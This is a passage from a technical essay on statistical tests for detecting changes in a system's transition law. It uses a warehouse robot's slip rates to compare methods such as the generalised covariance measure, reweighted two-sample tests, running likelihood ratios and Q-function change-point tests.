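Steps 3 and 4 check coefficients and variances separately, so Pfister and his co-authors call this the decoupled test. They compared it with a combined test, which is close to the Chow test that Peters and his co-authors used. The combined test fits a model to one regime, uses it to predict the other, and divides the mean squared prediction error by the model's residual variance in the first regime.

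This is an inefficient way to detect a change in coefficients. Suppose the effect of the action on speed changes by b. The prediction error then changes from ε to about ε + b·a, and if the action has mean zero, the expected squared error grows from σ² to σ² + b²·Var(a). When b is small, b² is much smaller. With σ² = Var(a) = 1, b = 0.1 and 1,000 steps in each regime, the mean squared error rises by 1%, while the ratio of the two regimes' mean squared errors varies by about 6% by chance. The difference between the two estimated coefficients has a standard error of about 0.045, so a change of 0.1 is more than two standard errors.

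In general, the smallest change in coefficients that the decoupled test can detect shrinks roughly like n^(−1/2) as the number of steps n grows, whereas for the combined test it shrinks like n^(−1/4). To detect a change half as large, the decoupled test needs four times as much data and the combined test sixteen times as much. This matched simulations in which Pfister and his co-authors made the change in coefficients shrink in proportion to log(n)/√n. The decoupled test still detected the change as n grew, but the combined test did not. Both tests detect changes in the noise variance at the faster rate, n^(−1/2).

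The quicker method from 2015, which compares only the means and variances of pooled residuals, can miss a change. Pfister and his co-authors give an example with 200 observations in which the effect of the input flips from 1 to −1 halfway through. The pooled regression estimates an effect of about zero, and the residuals have the same distribution in both halves, so more data wouldn't help. The decoupled test detects the flip because it regresses the residuals on the inputs within each regime.

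### Changes at unknown dates

Pfister and his co-authors designed their method for data without known regimes, so it can also look for changes at unknown dates, such as the start of wear in a wheel. The tester divides the record at a grid of dates and compares each block of time with the blocks that don't overlap it or with the rest of the record. The overall statistic is the largest result from these comparisons or the sum of the results. Because the tester computes the same overall statistic on the artificial data, the p-value already allows for the number of comparisons. For gradual wear, Pfister and his co-authors suggest fitting a smooth curve to the residuals over time and testing whether it is flat.

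Splitting the data into regimes at detected dates of change can invalidate the test if the outcome influences the division. If an engineer sorts the robot's days into those with many slips and those with few, slip rates on wet floor will differ between the groups even if the floor never changed. Looking for changes in the outcome alone can also waste information. In one example, a shift in two inputs was not visible in the outcome. When regimes were based only on the visible change, the p-value for a wrong set of inputs was 0.554, whereas a fine grid gave 0.039.

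Not knowing the dates made little difference in simulations with 100 to 500 observations and two changes. The method found the causes nearly as often with a grid of ten dates as with a grid placed on the true dates, especially when the statistic was a sum. In another simulation with 200 observations, the true changes came after observations 15 and 30. With those dates, the method identified one of the causes in about 20% of runs, and splitting the long final stretch into smaller blocks raised that rate. These simulations measure how well the method rejects wrong sets when inputs change, which is not a direct measure of how often it would detect a change in the transition law.

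The method also extends to autoregressive series, in which the outcome depends on its own past. The tester adds the last p values of every variable to the regression:

Y_t = (chosen predictors at time t)·β + (all variables at times t−1, …, t−p)·B + ε_t

For a transition model, this means including several past states. Pfister and his co-authors state that the test keeps its level here too, but the argument is less secure than before because each recorded input partly results from earlier noise, so a tester can't strictly hold the inputs fixed while redrawing the noise.

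They applied this version to monetary policy, testing nine candidate causes of changes in the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc on monthly data from January 1999 to January 2017. The coefficients were fairly stable over time but the variance of the residuals was not, so only tests sensitive to variance could reject the empty set. With four lags, three such tests identified Swiss GDP and the share of foreign currency investments on the Swiss National Bank's balance sheet as causes at the 5% level. The combined test lacked the power to do so. Both results are economically plausible, though nobody knows the true causes well enough to check them.

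With only one lag, the more powerful tests rejected every set of predictors. Some sets passed once the model included more lags, so missing history may explain the rejections better than a change in the mechanism. But with extra lags the model also begins to fit noise, which reduces the tests' power, so a set may pass even if the mechanism changed.

### Curved dynamics

Linear tests can mistake a new policy for a change in dynamics when the dynamics are curved, and they can also miss real changes. Heinze-Deml et al. give an example in which the coefficients and the noise variance are the same in both regimes but the shape of the noise differs. This could happen with a robot that used to make many small errors and now makes a few large ones.

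They therefore tested the conditional independence of the outcome and the regime label directly, using six methods that allow for nonlinear relationships. A fairly simple one, the invariant residual distribution test, performed well across a wide range of simulations. It fits one flexible model to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same distribution in every regime. High power was hard to achieve with any of the six methods when the outcome had more than two direct causes. This is discouraging for robotics, where the next state usually depends on more than two variables. But some of the difficulty probably comes from having to reject every wrong set of variables, which isn't necessary when testing (S, A) alone.

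For a transition model, the residual test trains one model on data from both regimes and compares its errors between them. Like the ordinary monitors described earlier, the test can reject when the dynamics haven't changed, because a new policy visits states where the noise is larger or the model fits badly. It has the right level only if the noise doesn't depend on the state and the model fits well in all the states the policies visit.

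Two of the other methods each help with part of this problem. The first predicts quantiles of the outcome instead of its average. If the model estimates the 90% quantile correctly in every state, a tenth of the outcomes should exceed it in each regime, however noisy the wet floor is. This test could still miss the reversed steering motor, because extra exceedances in one direction would offset missing ones in the other. The second method trains one model with the regime label and one without, then compares their predictions on new data. The label would improve predictions a great deal if the motor were reversed, but not if only the amount of noise had changed. An engineer can run both tests at half the usual level each, but the level is still only approximate because it depends on how well the models fit. Pfister and Peters similarly warn in *seqICP* that the linear version of their software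 has a guaranteed level, but the nonlinear version, which shuffles residuals over time, is only approximately correct.

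## How can two conditional distributions be compared when their inputs differ?

A test of the transition law has to compare next states between regimes that visit different states and take different actions. Statisticians call this a conditional two-sample test. The simplest version groups steps with the same state and action, then compares the regimes' next states within each group. This section assumes that steps are independent, although steps along a real trajectory are not.

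For the robot's fast steps, the groups are wet and dry floor:

| Floor | Slips, old policy | Slips, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Dry | 45 of 900 (5%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |
| All | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) | 125 of 1,000 (12.5%) |

As before, the pooled comparison in the bottom row rejects (its z-statistic is about 4.6), while the other two rows show no difference.

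To combine the wet and dry rows into one test, the tester works out how many slips to expect from the new policy in each row if slipping depended only on the floor. The new policy took 500 of the 600 wet steps, so it should have 100 of the 120 wet slips. It took 500 of the 1,400 dry steps, so it should have 25 of the 70 dry slips. Both numbers match the actual counts, so the differences between actual and expected slips add up to zero. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test is based on this sum. For an exact p-value, the tester can shuffle the regime labels many times within each row. Shuffling them across rows would be a mistake, because it would also remove the difference in how often the two policies drive on wet floor.

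With continuous states, almost no two steps share the same state and action, so each row would contain a single step. The tester therefore has to use information from similar steps. No test can keep its false positive rate at the chosen level for every continuous distribution and still have power, so each method needs assumptions about what it can estimate well.

### Correlating residuals

The generalised covariance measure, which Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters published in 2020, extends the row-by-row comparison to continuous states. Let x stand for the state and action together, let y be one coordinate of the next state, and let E be 0 for the old regime and 1 for the new one. The test has four steps:

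1. Regress y on x, using steps from both regimes, to estimate the expected outcome f(x).
2. Regress E on x to estimate g(x), the probability that a step at x comes from the new regime.
3. For each step, multiply the two residuals: R = (y − f(x)) · (E − g(x)).
4. Compute T = √n · (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R), and reject at the 0.05 level if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Under the invariance hypothesis, the products average to zero. In the robot example, f is 0.20 on wet floor and 0.05 on dry floor, while g is 5/6 and 5/14 respectively. The products then sum to the actual number of slips minus the expected number, which is zero here, so T = 0. If both regressions ignore wetness, T is 4.6, as in the pooled comparison.

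Accuracy in one regression reduces the effect of errors in the other. If the estimate of f is off by δ at some x and the estimate of g is off by η, the average product there is off by only δη. In large samples the test keeps its level if this product shrinks faster than 1/√n, so each regression can converge more slowly than that. In the robot example, the sum is zero even if the slip regression ignores wetness, as long as the label regression accounts for it correctly.

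The method averages over all steps, so it can miss a change that affects only some of them. When the wet floor gets worse under the old policy, T is only about 1.8, too low to reject the null hypothesis, because the 1,800 dry steps add noise but no signal. The earlier test on the wet steps alone detected this change. If the dry floor improved at the same time, the two changes could cancel out. The method could also miss a reversed steering motor or a change in the amount of noise.

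The projected covariance measure, a successor to the generalised covariance measure, uses part of the data to learn where and in which direction the regime label shifts the expected outcome, then tests for that shift in the rest. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) ran both methods on a simulated change in which the noise shrinks and one of ten inputs, whose effect was positive about as often as negative, stops affecting the outcome. The generalised covariance measure rejected the hypothesis of no change in 6% of runs with a sample size of 500 and 4% with 2,000, about as often as if nothing had changed. The projected covariance measure rejected it in 99% and 100% of runs, respectively.

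### Does it matter that the regime labels are fixed?

The theory behind the generalised covariance measure treats E, the regime label, as drawn at random for each step. But an engineer who compares 1,000 steps from before an update with 1,000 from after it has fixed those numbers in advance.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, accept that splitting the data by label turns a conditional independence problem with a two-valued label into a two-sample problem. But they argue that the reverse is not possible in general, because it does not seem sensible to test whether an outcome is independent of a label that isn't random.

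Lee and colleagues agree that the existing theory doesn't cover fixed labels, but show how to get around this. The hypothesis is the same in both problems, and only the sampling differs, so their solution is to make the numbers random again. With 1,000 steps in each regime, it works as follows:

1. Choose a total slightly below 2,000. Their formula gives 1,853 for one reasonable setting.
2. Draw the number of old steps from a binomial distribution with 1,853 trials and probability 1/2, and make up the rest with new steps.
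3. If the draw asks for more steps than a regime has, do not reject.
4. Otherwise, shuffle the selected steps and run any conditional independence test on them.

The selected steps behave like a sample with random labels. If the chosen test has the right level and detects a given change in large samples, the converted test does too. The number of discarded steps grows only slightly faster than √n, so the share lost becomes negligible as n grows. In simulations, the power of four converted tests differed from their power on data with truly random labels by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

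Lee and colleagues also give a tighter formula, which keeps 1,954 of the 2,000 steps at the same setting. But the binomial draw would then require too many steps from one regime about 29% of the time, limiting the power to about 71%. The first formula is therefore safer unless the tester makes such draws much rarer by changing the setting.

Some tests don't need the conversion from fixed labels to random ones. On average, it changes the labels of at most about √n/2 steps, or 22 out of 2,000. In the generalised covariance measure, each of those steps contributes a product with mean zero, so T hardly changes. This doesn't hold if the tester skips the regression for f and averages y · (E − g(x)) instead. Suppose y is always 1, half the steps are new, and g(x) = 1/2. The sum of E − 1/2 varies between samples when labels are random, but it is always zero when there are equal numbers of old and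 new steps, so a cutoff for one case is wrong for the other.

In one simulation setting with a sample size of 2,000, RCIT, a fast approximate kernel test, falsely rejected in 50% of runs without the conversion and 5% with it. The conversion also shuffles the data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixed labels. In two other settings, the conversion made little difference. It also raised the false rejection rate of one test based on variable importance from 4–7% to 25–28% when the test used random forests.

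### Reweighting the old data

Another approach is to give the old steps weights so that their states and actions match those of the new ones. The new policy has 50% of its fast steps on wet floor and the old one has 10%, so each old wet step gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each old dry step a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted slip rate of the old steps is then

0.1 × 5 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.05 ≈ 0.125

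which is the new policy's slip rate. For continuous inputs, the weight is the density ratio r(x), which is how common x is under the new regime divided by how common it is under the old one. If the transition law is unchanged, the weighted old steps have the same joint distribution of state, action and next state as the new steps. The tester can then use a weighted version of an ordinary two-sample test.

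Weighting leaves the 1,000 old steps with about as much information as 360 unweighted ones, by a standard formula for effective sample size. The tester also has to estimate r(x), usually with a classifier that predicts the regime from x.

Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, combine the weights with conformal prediction, a technique that judges a new observation by its rank among earlier ones. Their test has these steps:

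1. Use part of the data to estimate r(x) and a score V(x, y), which is the probability density of y given x under the old law divided by that under the new law.
2. Reserve K of the remaining new steps, and give each one its own batch of m old steps.
3. For each reserved step, add up the weights of the old steps with a lower score. Divide by the total weight of the batch and the new step, and break ties at random. Call the result U.
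4. Compute T = √(12K) · (1/2 − mean of U), and reject at the 0.05 level if T is above 1.645.

If the law is unchanged, U is uniform between 0 and 1, so its mean is 1/2 and its variance is 1/12. New steps tend to have low scores if the law has changed, and the mean of U then falls below 1/2. The separate batches keep the values of U independent.

The test keeps its level in large samples with any score, and a poor score only reduces the power. But when the inputs differ, the error in r(x) must be small compared with 1/√K. The test also uses a lot of data. With 1,000 old steps and batches of ten, Hu and Lei's rule of thumb allows at most 50 values of U.

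In Hu and Lei's simulations, the test's level was about right when logistic regression supplied the weights in settings that suited it, but random forests failed to hold the level in every model they tried. Hu and Lei suggest treating a high classifier error rate on new data as a warning sign. However, the error rate will also be high if the regimes visit nearly the same states, which is the easiest case for reweighting.

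### Correcting for errors in the weights

Chen and Lei (2024), in *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing*, make this test less sensitive to errors in the weights. They compare every old step (x, y) with every new step (x*, y*) and average the quantity

r(x) · 1{V(x, y) < V(x*, y*)}

where the second factor is 1 if the old step has the lower score and 0 otherwise. The average should be 1/2 if the law is unchanged, but any error in r(x) shifts it directly. Chen and Lei therefore add the correction

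α(x*) − r(x) · α(x)

where α(x) is the probability that an old-law outcome at x has a lower score than a randomly chosen new step. With the true weights, the correction averages to zero. With estimated weights, it removes most of the error, and the remaining bias is the average over old steps of

(estimated r − true r) · (true α − estimated α)

Like the generalised covariance measure, the test requires only that the product of two errors be small. If both errors are around 10%, their product is around 1%.

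In a simulation with five inputs and a sample size of 250, the correction raised the power from 32% to 64%, at a false rejection rate of 3.4%. With a sample size of 1,000, the power rose from 80% to 99%. These sample sizes exclude the data used to estimate the score, which was twice as large. Chen and Lei also removed points whose true density ratios were extreme, but a tester wouldn't know those ratios in practice.

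The correction mattered even more with 500 inputs. The uncorrected test falsely rejected in 61% of runs with a sample size of 250 and in 25% with 2,000. The correction reduced these rates to 15% and 7.6%, still above the intended 5%.

### Classifiers and kernels

Lee and colleagues apply the weights to two other kinds of test. In one, they train a classifier to distinguish new steps from weighted old steps and measure its weighted accuracy on held-out steps. If the law is unchanged, the expected accuracy is 1/2. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of 1/2 plus half the total variation distance between the two distributions, so a good enough classifier can detect any kind of change.

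The other test uses a kernel k(v, w), a measure of similarity between two complete steps. A common choice is close to 1 for similar steps and close to 0 for very different ones. The statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (average similarity between new steps) + (weighted average similarity between old steps) − 2 · (weighted average similarity between new and old steps)

With suitable kernels, a kernel-based measure of the difference between two conditional distributions is zero only if the distributions are the same. The test statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis has no simple form, so Lee and colleagues approximate it by multiplying the terms for pairs of steps by random normal numbers and recomputing the statistic many times. In a faster version, they divide the steps into blocks, and the average over many blocks is roughly normal.

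Both tests need good weights, and estimating them takes much of the data. Lee and colleagues tried the full kernel test with a sample size of 500 and a linear law. When they used only 20% of the data to estimate the weights, the test falsely rejected in 74% of runs. With 80%, the false rejection rate fell to 8%, but the test detected a real change in only 47% of runs.

A tester can avoid the weights by comparing outcomes only between steps with similar inputs. Yan and Zhang do this with the conditional energy distance. At a given x, it is the square root of

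2 · E|y_old − y_new| − E|y_old − y_old′| − E|y_new − y_new′|

where y_old and y_old′ are independent outcomes under the old law, and similarly for the new law. The squared distance is zero only if the two laws agree at x. For an outcome that is either a slip or no slip, it equals twice the squared difference between the slip probabilities. If the slip probability on wet floor rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the squared distance there is 0.08.

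Since hardly any steps share exactly the same x, the test gives more weight to pairs of steps with similar inputs. It then combines the distances over all x, weighting each by the square of the product of the two regimes' densities. This weighting keeps the calculation manageable, but changes in rarely visited states have little effect on the result. If the product of the densities is one-ninth as large in one region as in another, an equally large change there gets 1/81 of the weight.

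Yan and Zhang compute the p-value with a local bootstrap. Like Hansen's bootstrap, it keeps the recorded inputs, but it replaces each outcome with one drawn from similar steps in both regimes. The method needs smooth densities, and comparing similar steps gets harder as the number of inputs grows. With four or more inputs, the smoothing bias is no longer negligible compared with the random error.

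The calculation is also slow, taking on the order of n⁴ operations when computed directly, where n is the total number of steps. Lee and colleagues timed later versions on data with six inputs and a sample size of 2,000. Those versions took over 300 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for the generalised covariance measure with random forests and 0.13 seconds for RCIT.

### The two-classifier identity

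The classifier that supplies the weights predicts the regime from the state and action. If we add a second classifier that also takes the next state as input, we can estimate the ratio of the two transition laws without modeling either one.

Suppose there are n₁ new steps and n₀ old ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a complete step is new are

odds(s, a, s′) = (n₁/n₀) · [P_new(s, a) / P_old(s, a)] · [P_new(s′ | s, a) / P_old(s′ | s, a)]

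Without the next state, the last factor disappears:

odds(s, a) = (n₁/n₀) · [P_new(s, a) / P_old(s, a)]

Dividing the first equation by the second and taking logarithms gives

log [P_new(s′ | s, a) / P_old(s′ | s, a)] = log odds(s, a, s′) − log odds(s, a)

The sample sizes cancel if both classifiers are trained on the same ratio of old to new steps. Otherwise, the tester first subtracts log(n₁/n₀) from each classifier's log-odds, using the step counts from that classifier's training set.

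The identity holds for the robot's counts. When only the policy changes, there are 100 new and 20 old slips on wet floor, so the odds that such a slip is new are 100/20 = 5. The odds that any wet step is new are also 500/100 = 5, so the log ratio is zero. When the policy stays the same and the wet floor gets more slippery, the odds are 40/20 = 2 for a wet slip and 100/100 = 1 for any wet step. The log ratio is then log 2, which is correct because the slip probability doubles. Checking code against such a table is worthwhile because ratios are easy to invert. Chen and Lei, for example, print a formula for the weights that gives their inverse.

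Off-dynamics reinforcement learning uses this identity to train an agent in one environment, often a simulator, for use in another with different dynamics. The log ratio corrects the reward to discourage the agent from relying on transitions that would be unlikely in the second environment. Hu and Lei get the score for their rank test in the same way, by dividing the ratio for complete steps by the ratio for inputs.

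The identity alone is not a test. The estimated log ratio is almost never exactly zero, even if the dynamics haven't changed, so the tester needs to know how large it can get by chance. A natural attempt is to check, on new data, whether the second classifier predicts the regime better than the first. There are two problems with this:

- **The first classifier may fit badly.** The next state contains information about the current one, so it can help the second classifier even when the law is unchanged. This can happen if both classifiers are linear and the next state is a curved function of the current one.
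- **Both classifiers may fit well.** If the law is unchanged, their predictions are then nearly identical. The differences between their errors are close to zero, and the usual normal approximation for the average difference becomes unreliable.

One solution is to use the negated log ratio as the score in Hu and Lei's rank test. Errors in the second classifier then reduce only the test's power, though the weights must still be accurate. Another is to adapt Yan and Zhang's bootstrap. For each bootstrap sample, the tester keeps all states, actions and regime labels, draws new next states from a single transition model fitted to both regimes, and retrains both classifiers. The test's level then depends on how well that model, including its noise, fits the data.

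### Level and power in simulations

In 2026, Lee and colleagues compared twelve tests, with 500 runs per setting. The table shows results for eight of them, for a linear law with ten inputs, heavy-tailed noise and a sample size of 500. The change adds 0.5 to every outcome in one regime. With weak overlap, the means of four inputs differ by one standard deviation between the regimes. With strong overlap, all inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

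| Test | False rejections, weak overlap | Power, weak overlap | False rejections, strong overlap | Power, strong overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised covariance measure | 3% | 31% | 4% | 62% |
| Projected covariance measure | 2% | 9% | 6% | 66% |
| RCIT | 6% | 23% | 9% | 78% |
| Hu and Lei's rank test | 4% | 23% | 5% | 94% |
| Chen and Lei's corrected test | 3% | 30% | 2% | 87% |
| Weighted classifier | 3% | 4% | 16% | 52% |
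| Weighted kernel (full MMD) | 13% | 14% | 7% | 64% |
| Conditional energy distance | 6% | 23% | 6% | 72% |

With 500 runs, a test whose true false rejection rate is 5% will usually show an observed rate between 3% and 7%. When overlap was weak, the weighted classifier and weighted kernel tests had power below 10% even with a sample size of 2,000, while the generalised covariance measure reached 70%. Much of this difference comes from the weights, since 1,000 weighted steps are equivalent to only about 18 unweighted ones here, by the same formula that gave 360 for the robot.

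Which test performs better depends on the type of change. When one input loses its effect and the noise shrinks, Hu and Lei's test rejected in 5% to 7% of runs at every sample size from 200 to 2,000, even with strong overlap. The full kernel test, using half the data for the weights, detected the change in 97% of runs with a sample size of 200. Its false rejection rate was 8%.

More data can make a test with wrong weights worse. In another simulation, the inputs followed beta distributions, so the true log density ratio was curved, but Lee and colleagues estimated it with a linear logistic regression. The full kernel test falsely rejected in 60% of runs with a sample size of 200 and in 83% with 2,000. More data reduces the random error but not the error in the weights, so the test becomes more likely to reject when nothing has changed. The conditional energy distance test falsely rejected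 in at most 4% of runs, but its power was also at most 6%.

A more flexible model for the weights can reduce false rejections. On superconductor data with 81 inputs, several weighted tests rejected too often when the weights were estimated with linear logistic regression, and switching to kernel logistic regression largely fixed this. The switch also increased the running time of the fastest kernel test from 0.13 to 10.9 seconds at a sample size of 2,000. The generalised covariance measure did not need these weights, but its false rejection rate also rose with the sample size on these data.

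An engineer can check a test's level, its rate of false rejections, on the system's own records. The engineer randomly splits the steps from one regime into two halves, then resamples one half so that some states and actions come up more often, using only the state and action to choose steps. The two halves now have different inputs but the same transition law, so any rejection is false. Chen and Lei built this kind of comparison from 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. For the robot, the resampled half should have about as many wet steps as the new policy produces, since a test that keeps its level under a small shift in inputs may lose it under a larger one.

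## What changes when the data come from the system's own trajectories?

Most of the tests described so far treat steps as independent draws. A robot's steps are not independent, because each step starts in the state where the last one ended, and the robot's policy may depend on what happened earlier. This dependence can make a test reject too often even if the transition law never changes.

One reason is that errors repeat. Suppose a fitted model underestimates how often the robot slips in one aisle, and the robot takes 50 steps in a row there. All 50 residuals will be biased in the same direction, so a test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence that the dynamics changed.

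A policy that has learned from earlier data causes a different error. Suppose a warehouse has ten wet aisles, all with a slip probability of 0.20, and the robot takes 100 fast steps in each. The engineers then deploy a policy that uses only the aisle with the fewest slips. Because the policy selected that aisle for its low count, the aisle had about 14 slips on average, but the next 100 steps there will produce about 20. At the 5% level, a standard test of two proportions will wrongly find a change in about 15% of such comparisons, nearly always because the floor seems to have become more slippery.

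The number of visits to each state is also random, and it can depend on the outcomes. Suppose every robot in a large fleet drives fast on wet floor until it slips, then slows down there for good. If the probability of a slip is 0.20 per fast step on wet floor, each robot takes five such steps on average and slips once. But the average of the robots' individual slip rates is about 0.40, because a robot that slips on its first step has a rate of 1.00 and counts as much as one that first slips on step 20. Dividing the fleet's total slips by its total fast steps on wet floor gives the correct rate of 0.20.

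### Why deviations from a known law average to zero

Totals work here because of a property that holds for any function of the next state. Suppose the tester knows the reference law P₀(s′ | s, a), and the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. Let H_t be the full record up to and including the state s_t and the action a_t. Let f be a bounded function of the next state, such as 1 if the robot slipped and 0 otherwise. Its predicted mean is

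m(s, a) = Σ P₀(s′ | s, a) · f(s′), summed over all next states s′

and the deviation at step t is

D_t = f(s_{t+1}) − m(s_t, a_t)

If the reference law still holds, the next state depends on the past only through s_t and a_t. Therefore

E[D_t | H_t] = E[f(s_{t+1}) | s_t, a_t] − m(s_t, a_t) = 0

The policy doesn't appear in this calculation because the action is already part of H_t when the next state occurs. This is true whether the robot chose its action at random, copied a human driver or trained on every earlier step.

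Deviations at different steps are also uncorrelated. If step u comes after step t, then D_t is part of the record H_u, so

E[D_t · D_u] = E[D_t · E[D_u | H_u]] = 0

The variance of the total deviation is therefore the sum of the variances at each step, as it would be if the steps were independent. A running total of such deviations is a martingale. In large samples, the total divided by the square root of its predicted variance is roughly normal, as long as the random visit counts don't make that variance too unpredictable.

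The tester can also multiply each deviation by a weight, as long as H_t determines the weight. For example, a reversed steering motor may leave the average deviation in heading at zero, but multiplying each deviation by the sign of the steering command will reveal the fault. The comparison of aisles failed because it broke this rule. Whether an old step counted depended on which aisle the engineers later chose, and that choice depended on slips during or after that step. If they had known the slip probability of 0.20, they could have compared it with the slip rate in the new steps alone.

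### A running likelihood-ratio test

A particular choice of f gives a test that engineers can check after every step. Let Q(s′ | s, a) be an alternative law that describes a change they want to detect, and let f be the ratio Q/P₀. If P₀ allows every transition that Q allows, the predicted mean of this ratio is

Σ P₀(s′ | s, a) · [Q(s′ | s, a) / P₀(s′ | s, a)] = Σ Q(s′ | s, a) = 1

The running likelihood ratio is the product of these ratios over all steps so far:

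L_n = [Q(s₂ | s₁, a₁) / P₀(s₂ | s₁, a₁)] · … · [Q(s_{n+1} | s_n, a_n) / P₀(s_{n+1} | s_n, a_n)]

L_n starts at 1, and under the reference law each new factor has an expected value of 1 given the past. The engineers sound the alarm when L_n first reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.

To see why this limits false alarms, suppose the test freezes the ratio as soon as it reaches 1/α and the alarm sounds. The ratio is never negative, and its expected value after any number of steps is still 1. If the probability of an alarm by then is q, that expected value is at least q/α, so q is at most α. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds however long the test runs.

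This guarantee holds under any policy, including one that keeps learning. The probability of a whole trajectory also includes the policy's action probabilities, but these are the same under both laws and cancel in the ratio, so the engineers don't need to know them.

In the robot example, the reference law uses the original slip probabilities, and the alternative raises only the wet-floor probability, from 0.20 to 0.40. Dry steps leave the ratio unchanged. Each slip on wet floor multiplies it by 0.40/0.20 = 2, and each wet step without a slip multiplies it by 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. If nothing has changed, the average factor on wet floor is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, whether the policy sends the robot there on 10% of its fast steps or 50%. If the slip probability has doubled, the ratio typically reaches 20 after about 30 wet steps. After 100 wet steps with 40 slips, it would be about 35,000.

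The test's power depends on the choice of alternative. If the wet floor became less slippery, this ratio would shrink and the alarm would probably never sound. The engineers can avoid this by updating Q from the data, as long as they fix its prediction for each step before they see the next state. The average factor is then still 1, so the guarantee still holds.

The ratio also tends to fall before a change occurs. After 100 wet steps with the usual 20 slips, it is down to about 0.0001, and a real change would have to make up this loss before the alarm could sound. One remedy is to start a separate ratio at each of, say, 1,000 possible dates of change and average them, counting each ratio as 1 until its date arrives. The average keeps the same guarantee, but a ratio that starts at the right moment might have to reach 20,000 to trigger the alarm on its own, which takes about 95 wet steps instead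 of 30.

### When the reference law is an estimate

Engineers rarely know the reference law. If they replace m(s, a) with an estimate, the expected value of each deviation equals the error in that estimate. The policy determines how often each error enters the total, so a new policy that often visits a badly estimated state can cause a false alarm.

This can happen with ordinary errors. Suppose the robot slipped on 24 of its 100 old wet steps, although the true probability is 0.20. This count is only one standard error above the expected 20. If the engineers treat 0.24 as the known probability and the new policy slips on 100 of 500 wet steps, the test statistic is −2.1, and they will conclude that the floor has changed. A test that allows for the uncertainty in both rates gives −0.9.

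The running ratio loses its guarantee too. Suppose the estimate was 0.16 and the true value is 0.20. As the alternative Q learns from the new steps and gets close to 0.20, the natural logarithm of the ratio begins to grow by about 0.006 per wet step on average, so the alarm will eventually sound even though the floor never changed.

One way to restore the guarantee is to replace P₀ in the denominator with the single law that best fits the whole record, old and new, and to refit that law after every step. If nothing has changed and the true law is among the candidates, the best-fitting law fits at least as well as the true one, so the new ratio is never larger than the ratio with the true law in the denominator. False alarms therefore stay within the limit under any policy.

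This protection greatly reduces the test's power. Suppose the robot slips on 20 of 100 old wet steps and 40 of 100 new ones. The alternative predicts each step from earlier steps in the same regime, using the estimate (slips so far + ½)/(steps so far + 1). If the engineers know that the old slip probability was 0.20, they need only the new steps, and the ratio reaches about 2,800. If they don't know it, the ratio ends at about 0.8, and they would need about 180 wet steps in each regime, with the same slip rates, for it to reach 20.

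### Testing the optimal action values

Statisticians have also developed tests for records of many separate trajectories, such as one per patient. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the optimal action-value function (Q-function) stays constant over time. This function, Q(s, a), is the total reward a system can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

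For finite sets of states and actions and bounded rewards, Li and colleagues prove that if the transition law and the reward function are constant, the optimal Q-function is constant too, but the reverse is not true. Suppose a slip reduces the robot's reward by 10 points and has no lasting effect. If the slip probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40 while the penalty falls to 5 points, the expected penalty stays at 2 points, so the optimal Q-function is unchanged even though the transition law is different. The table shows how some other changes affect the transition law and the optimal Q-function.

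| Change | Transition law | Optimal Q-function |
|---|---|---|
| New policy only | Same | Same |
| Slips carry the robot left instead of right, to an equally good position | Changed | Same |
| Slip probability doubles, penalty halves | Changed | Same |
| Slip probability doubles, penalty stays the same | Changed | Changed |
| Each delivery earns half as much reward | Same | Changed |

With enough data, a test of the transition law would catch the changes in the second, third and fourth rows, while a test of the optimal Q-function would catch those in the fourth and fifth. Testing the Q-function makes sense for Li and colleagues, who want to know which past data they can still use to train a policy. They also consider the transition law hard to test when the state has many coordinates, because its output, the next state, has just as many.

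Their test works as follows:

1. For each candidate date, estimate the optimal Q-function separately from the data before and after it.
2. Average the absolute difference between the two estimates over the recorded states and actions. Multiply by a factor that gives less weight to dates near either end.
3. Take the largest result over all candidate dates, excluding those too close to the ends.
4. Get a p-value much as in Hansen's bootstrap, by multiplying each step's prediction error by a random normal number and recomputing the statistic many times.

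Two other versions of the test use the largest difference over all states and actions instead of the average. The prediction error in step 4 is

δ_t = r_t + γ · max Q(s_{t+1}, a′) − Q(s_t, a_t)

where r_t is the reward and the maximum is over the next action a′. If Q is the true optimal function, this error has mean zero given the past. The reason is the same as for D_t, except that f now includes the reward as well as a function of the next state. The policy that collected the data may therefore change over time without making the hypothesis false.

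The proof still requires the policy to depend only on the current state and the date, and to take the relevant actions often enough. The trajectories must also be independent of one another. A policy that learns from all the trajectories as it runs would violate these conditions.

Li and colleagues simulated 25 or 100 trajectories of 100 steps each, with a change in the transition or reward function halfway through. In 100 runs per setting, the tests controlled the false rejection rate, and power increased with the number of trajectories. Gradual changes were harder to detect than abrupt ones. But the actions were fair coin flips both before and after the change, so these simulations don't show how often the tests would falsely reject when the policy changes.

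In a second set of simulations, the policy did learn from the data. The researchers followed 200 trajectories for another 200 steps, reversed the effect of the action about every 50 steps and retrained the policy on data collected since the last detected change. Their method usually earned more reward than a rival method, ODCP, which looks for changes in the distribution of states and rewards. Li and colleagues point out that ODCP may react to a change in the policy instead of a change in the environment, but they compared the methods on reward and did not measure false alarms.

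### Messages to medical interns

Li and colleagues applied their test to the 2018 Intern Health Study, which sent activity tips by phone to doctors in their first year of training. Interns might get used to the messages or tire of them, so the effect of a message could change over the year. Each week for 26 weeks, the study app sent each intern activity messages with probability 1/4. The state was the intern's average step counts in the previous two weeks, and sleep and mood in the previous week. The reward was the average step count in the current week.

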